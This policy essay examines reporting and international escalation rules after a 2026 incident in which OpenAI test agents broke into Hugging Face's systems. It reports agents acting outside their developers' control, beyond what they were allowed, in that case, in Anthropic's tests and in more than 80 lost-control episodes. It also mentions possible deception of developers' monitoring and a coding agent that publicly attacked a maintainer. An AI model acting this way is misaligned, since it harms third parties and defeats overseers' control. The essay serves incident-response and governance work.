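European Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI had informed them of the breach before making it public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Anthropic had also told them, before going public, that its own models had entered three companies' systems during tests. On 23 July, a Commission spokesman had confirmed OpenAI's notification, EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reports.

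At that point the Commission could only ask for more information. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August, and it issued its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The requests covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models on the market. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents, including how many there were and which took place in Europe.

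Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission was receiving incident reports but had no overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. Companies cannot report information they do not have, even when a rule sets a short deadline.

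In the United States, the most visible response came from state governments. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena in October and sued on 16 November. He argued that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models without proper oversight despite knowing they were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

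The suit alleges that OpenAI broke California's unfair competition law by misleading the public about safety and letting its agents enter other people's systems. It also alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community. Neither claim depends on a reporting threshold, so California can sue over an event it may never have required OpenAI to report.

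California wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also asks for $2,500 per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI had told the attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counts each of those incidents as one violation, the penalties would total about $200,000 and matter less than the orders.

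OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on either claim.

### Three investigators for six days

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best independent account and comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report. About 700 agents had joined the attack, according to Mission Local's summary of the outside investigation.

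OpenAI could redact the report, though Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. That is reassuring, but the investigation still depended heavily on OpenAI's cooperation. METR worked under an agreement with the company and had no legal right to evidence like the one air accident investigators have to the wreckage and the flight recorder.

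Six days is also short for an event of this size. METR itself has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such behaviour. These would trace it to particular training runs and check whether the developer's fix works. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, though a narrower first inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

A government outside the United States that doubted OpenAI's account could consult METR's published report, but it would not have the kind of records that settled the institutes' dispute over Llama's maths scores.

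### Did the EU's rules apply?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. Reports must go "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

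The Act defines a serious incident by its results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, defines "undue delay" in days. A first report is due within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI learned this on 20 July, so its first report was due by 25 July if the incident counted as a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI had contacted the Commission by then.

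Whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report is less certain. According to OpenAI (2026), the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that the company never intended to release. Some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official disagreed in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

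The official's reading makes practical sense, because a hospital that loses its records suffers the same harm whether or not the model responsible was on sale. But it also makes the duty depend on where the agents go. If two identical tests went wrong in the same way, one could reach a server used by European companies and the other a server in Brazil, and only the first would come under the Act. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the July break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

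The Act is also vague about how serious an incident must be to require reporting. A break-in that exposes a limited amount of private data is not obviously "serious harm to property". It might count as a breach of fundamental rights, since data protection is one of them, but a security engineer would struggle to settle that within five days.

OpenAI's handling of two other incidents shows the effect of this vagueness. It filed a report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring, but the Commission would not say when the report arrived (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). The Commission told Euractiv that it was in contact with OpenAI about the other incident, known as RubyGems, but had received no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Companies that want to obey the law will probably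 report too much for a while, and others will wait until someone asks.

The duty to report was already in force in July, but the Commission could not yet fine companies for failing to report. OpenAI's early notification is therefore mildly encouraging, although the company knew the Commission would gain that power in less than two weeks.

### California, New York and the missing injury

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses a different term, "critical safety incident". Developers of frontier models must report these incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

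Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the definition to the break-in. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm, ranging from a bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt, so only the fourth kind was left. It covers a model that:

- deceives its developer in order to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring
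- does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour
- thereby demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe

Arnold and Llerena think the second condition was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing the agents' skill at hacking and was not trying to provoke an attack on a real company. They are less sure about deception, since the agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task. The third condition is the hardest to satisfy, because an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries is far from a catastrophe, even if it shows that the models have become more capable.

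Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services took the same view with more confidence. He said at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. His office receives the reports, although his view is not a court ruling.

Arnold and Llerena point out a deeper fault in the definition. SB 53 requires a report only after the developer has determined whether a model deceived it and whether the risk has grown, but answering those questions takes an investigation. Even when the law applies, it requires little more than the date and a brief summary. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risk, including surprises in internal tests. A developer busy containing an attack could send a short notice first and the details later.

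OpenAI has asked California to toughen the AI law it once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027, so it could not have applied in July. FoxxeLabs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* describes the law's 72-hour deadline as more demanding than Europe's rules. The deadline is shorter for most kinds of incident, but it would not have mattered here, because an event outside the definition has no deadline.

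This leaves CISA's voluntary playbook as the American document that fits the break-in best, since the agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission.

### China's duty falls on the victim

Only China and the EU had incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI in July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). China's reporting duties appear in several sets of rules. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require companies that offer such services to the Chinese public to report illegal content and illegal use to the authorities. The measures do not cover research that a company has not opened to the public, so they would not apply to an internal test like OpenAI's.

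China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, fit the case more closely. They classify incidents by measures such as the amount of data leaked and the economic loss. The operator of the affected network must report any incident above the lowest level within one hour if critical infrastructure is involved, and within four hours in most other cases.

These deadlines are by far the shortest, but they apply to the victim. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company that hosts models, and the damage had been large enough, that company would have had to report the same day. Like Hugging Face on 16 July, it could have described what happened on its own servers but not who was responsible. It is less clear what would happen if a Chinese laboratory's test agents attacked a company in France. The network under attack would not be in China, and Chinese regulators would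 have to decide whether the laboratory had any duty to report.

### What a foreign government would hear

| Rule | What counts | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Foreign authorities | The July break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the AI Office | Without undue delay | The EU may tell them under a confidentiality agreement | Disputed. The duty was in force, the power to enforce it was not |
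| EU code of practice | As in the Act | Companies that signed the code, to the AI Office | Two to 15 days, five for a serious cybersecurity breach | As in the Act | Disputed, but OpenAI told the Commission in time |
| California's SB 53 | Three kinds of actual harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not among the recipients the law lists | Below the threshold, according to a state official |
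| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | Frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours | No duty to tell them | Not yet in force |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Larger incidents on networks in China | The network's operator, to Chinese authorities | One hour for critical infrastructure, four for most others | No duty to tell them | Probably outside, since the victim was abroad |

None of these rules requires one government to tell another about a breach. The EU's AI Act comes closest. Arnold and Llerena point to Article 78(5), which lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement. California may pass reports to its legislature and governor, the federal government and state agencies, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack. The reports are exempt from the state's public records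 law, so a foreign official could not obtain one through a public records request.

In July, OpenAI, rather than a government, told the European Commission about the breach. It did so because it sells its models in Europe, where European law applies to it. A country without such a law depends on the company or another government choosing to tell it. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. OpenAI says it has notified the organisations affected, but none of the five rules would have required anyone to tell the Australian government.

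The table also supports the Dalian players' finding that countries have no shared way to classify an AI incident. Hugging Face reported a crime to the police, the Commission received a notification of a possible serious incident, and California's emergency office saw nothing that its law required OpenAI to report. An official comparing incident counts in Europe and California would conclude that California was safer.

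### A threshold for an international response

Three months before the break-in, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, proposed a common test for deciding when an AI incident needs more than a national response. Countries would keep their own laws but use the same escalation thresholds. The researchers, most of them from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, started with 27 possible criteria and kept eight, which an assessor works through roughly in this order:

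1. Did an AI system contribute to the incident?
2. Is this kind of incident within the scope of the arrangement?
3. Does it meet a condition for immediate escalation?
4. Does it belong to a pattern of related incidents?
5. What kind of harm has it done, and how severe is it?
6. Could it spread across borders?
7. Could the harm be irreversible?
8. Was it a near miss that warns of something worse?

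The assessment ends in escalation to an international response, an alert that offers information or help, or no action.

Immediate escalation has a close parallel in public health. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of even a single case of smallpox. For most other outbreaks, officials answer four questions, including whether the event is unusual and whether it could spread abroad, and must notify the WHO if at least two answers are yes. Gomez and colleagues want similar automatic triggers for AI. Their examples are expert-level help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a dangerous model's weights (its trained parameters), and an AI system that has evaded its developer's control.

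Like the health rules, they also apply regardless of intent. A country must report an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate, because other countries need the warning in either case. For AI, the same approach would let governments start cooperating before they know who is to blame.

They borrow their treatment of patterns and near misses from finance. Under the EU's rules on digital resilience in banking and insurance, several small failures can count as one major incident if they have the same apparent cause. The Basel II banking standards cover near misses as well as losses. If eight companies each report that a chatbot gave one customer dangerous advice, the reports together might reveal a fault in a model that all eight use, even though no single report would matter much outside the country.

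Gomez and colleagues criticise the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 for relying on confirmed harm. A developer can see that someone has stolen its model but not what the thief does with it, so reports required only after confirmed harm will usually come late. In the July break-in, California's rule failed in the way the paper had described. This is better evidence for the criticism than most because the paper came before the break-in.

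The researchers tried their criteria on ten documented cases. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. One alert concerned a coding agent that had publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its work. The researchers acknowledge that ten cases cannot represent every risk and that other assessors might judge the cases differently. They suggest checking the criteria in tabletop exercises with several kinds of participants. This would be a good use of the format, because players' disagreements would show which criteria are too vague.

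### The July break-in against the eight criteria

The outcome depends on the date. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it and gained real access. Nobody knew whether a criminal was directing the agent or it had escaped from a laboratory, so the trigger for evading a developer's control was not clearly met. The harm was modest, and Hugging Face had found no damage to the models its customers download. But companies in many countries use its platform, and a worse attack could have spread through it. The breach looks like a near miss with a possible effect abroad, which would probably justify an alert.

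With an alert at that point, AI laboratories in several countries could have checked whether their own agents had contacted Hugging Face's servers in the previous week, and OpenAI would have had a reason to search its records on 16 July instead of three days later.

By 20 July the case for escalation was much stronger, because OpenAI knew that its agents had acted outside its control for days. An assessor might still object that other governments had nothing left to contain, because OpenAI had begun stopping the tests on 19 July. The published summary of the trigger refers to a system that "has evaded" control, which leaves unclear whether the system must still be outside control.

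On 30 July Anthropic disclosed its three cases. Similar behaviour had now appeared in models from two companies, which made the criterion on patterns relevant. Even an assessor who had issued only an alert for the first case would have had good grounds to escalate.

The trigger for evading control should be narrower. Read literally, it could cover many of the more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI says it lost control of agents during testing. If each led to an international response, officials abroad would soon stop treating them as urgent. A better trigger might require that the agents reached someone else's system, and perhaps also that the developer could not account for everything they did there. The July break-in would have met this test, but an agent that misbehaved for ten minutes on OpenAI's own computers would not.

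A larger gap is that AI has no international organisation to receive the escalation. In public health, countries notify the World Health Organization, whose director-general can declare an international emergency. Gomez and colleagues leave the choice of institutions open, so for now a government could use their test to determine that it should call for an international response, but not which institution to contact.

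### Writing the agreement before the crisis

Chatham House bases its case for drafting treaties and red lines in advance on timing. Few leaders will put political effort into a treaty about something that has not happened, and attention fades once a crisis has passed. During the crisis, leaders may want an agreement urgently, but their officials have no time to argue about what an "incident" is.

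Nuclear safety offers a precedent. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until instruments in Sweden had picked up the radiation two days later. By 26 September governments had a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents ready to sign. Five months is very fast for a treaty. It was possible partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the same subject in 1985, though hardly any government had been eager to make them binding before the accident.

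A draft for AI could be equally narrow. One clause might require a government to notify another country within 24 hours of learning that AI agents from its territory had entered systems there. A second could name the office that receives the notice, and a third could limit what the recipient may do with it. If such a draft had existed in July, the United States, the EU and Australia could have considered signing it in August, while ministers were still asking questions about Hugging Face.

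The weakness of this approach is that the draft may not fit the crisis. A treaty written around the theft of model weights would have helped little in July, when the problem was what the agents did to other people's systems. Red lines are especially likely to become outdated, because they list what AI must not do, and that list changes with each generation of models. Rules about who must notify whom, and how soon, should last longer.

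Isaak Mengesha, who also co-wrote the paper on capability-based planning, proposes that those who would have to respond exchange their plans in advance. This needs no treaty. The main benefit would be revealing sensible plans that fail when carried out together. In the case of the dosing assistant, country B might plan to isolate the data centre as soon as anyone suspects a faulty AI system, while country C might plan to move its hospitals' records to a backup in the same data centre. Each government could rehearse its own plan for years without noticing the conflict, but an official who read both plans would find it quickly.

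Exchanging plans would also help governments interpret each other's behaviour. If French officials know that Germany plans to disconnect certain networks within two hours of a warning, they are less likely to mistake the disconnection for an attack or a political gesture. Companies could benefit too. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had agreed beforehand to exchange technical details of any attack by an unidentified agent, they might have made the connection before 20 July.

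### Would rivals sign, or show their plans?

The main objection to both proposals is that states will not bind themselves or reveal plans to rivals. A government that promises to report incidents must embarrass its own companies, perhaps in front of a rival state that does not report its own incidents. Sharing a response plan is riskier still, because it may disclose which power stations get protection last, how many specialists are on call at night, and how much damage the government will tolerate before it acts, so an attacker could stay just below that level.

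The objection is strongest for complete plans, which no defence ministry would hand over. But other governments need only the parts that affect them, such as who will call, what evidence the caller will send, which shared services the country might cut off, and how to ask it to stop. A government can disclose this without saying which sites are vulnerable. Allies could exchange more and start without waiting for China or Russia.

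Rival states have made binding agreements before. In 1971, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Both later signed the convention that followed Chernobyl, which requires countries to report accidents at power stations but makes reporting accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary. An AI agreement could similarly cover commercial laboratories and leave out military systems. This would be a large omission, but the agreement would still have covered OpenAI's agents.

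A promise to report is less useful if nobody can tell when a country breaks it. Neighbouring countries can detect radiation that drifts across their borders, but a government could hide an AI incident on its own territory for months. The health rules were binding in December 2019, yet governments still argue about whether China reported the first COVID-19 cases quickly enough.

Incidents that matter to other countries are harder to hide, though, because they have a victim abroad. Hugging Face detected the attack and published what it knew five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, much as the Swedish instruments detected the Soviet accident before the Soviet government announced it. A government would have less to gain from staying silent about its laboratory's incident if it knew the victims would probably speak up. Victims also need somewhere to report, even when they do not know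 who attacked them, and most of the AI rules in the table require only the developer to report.
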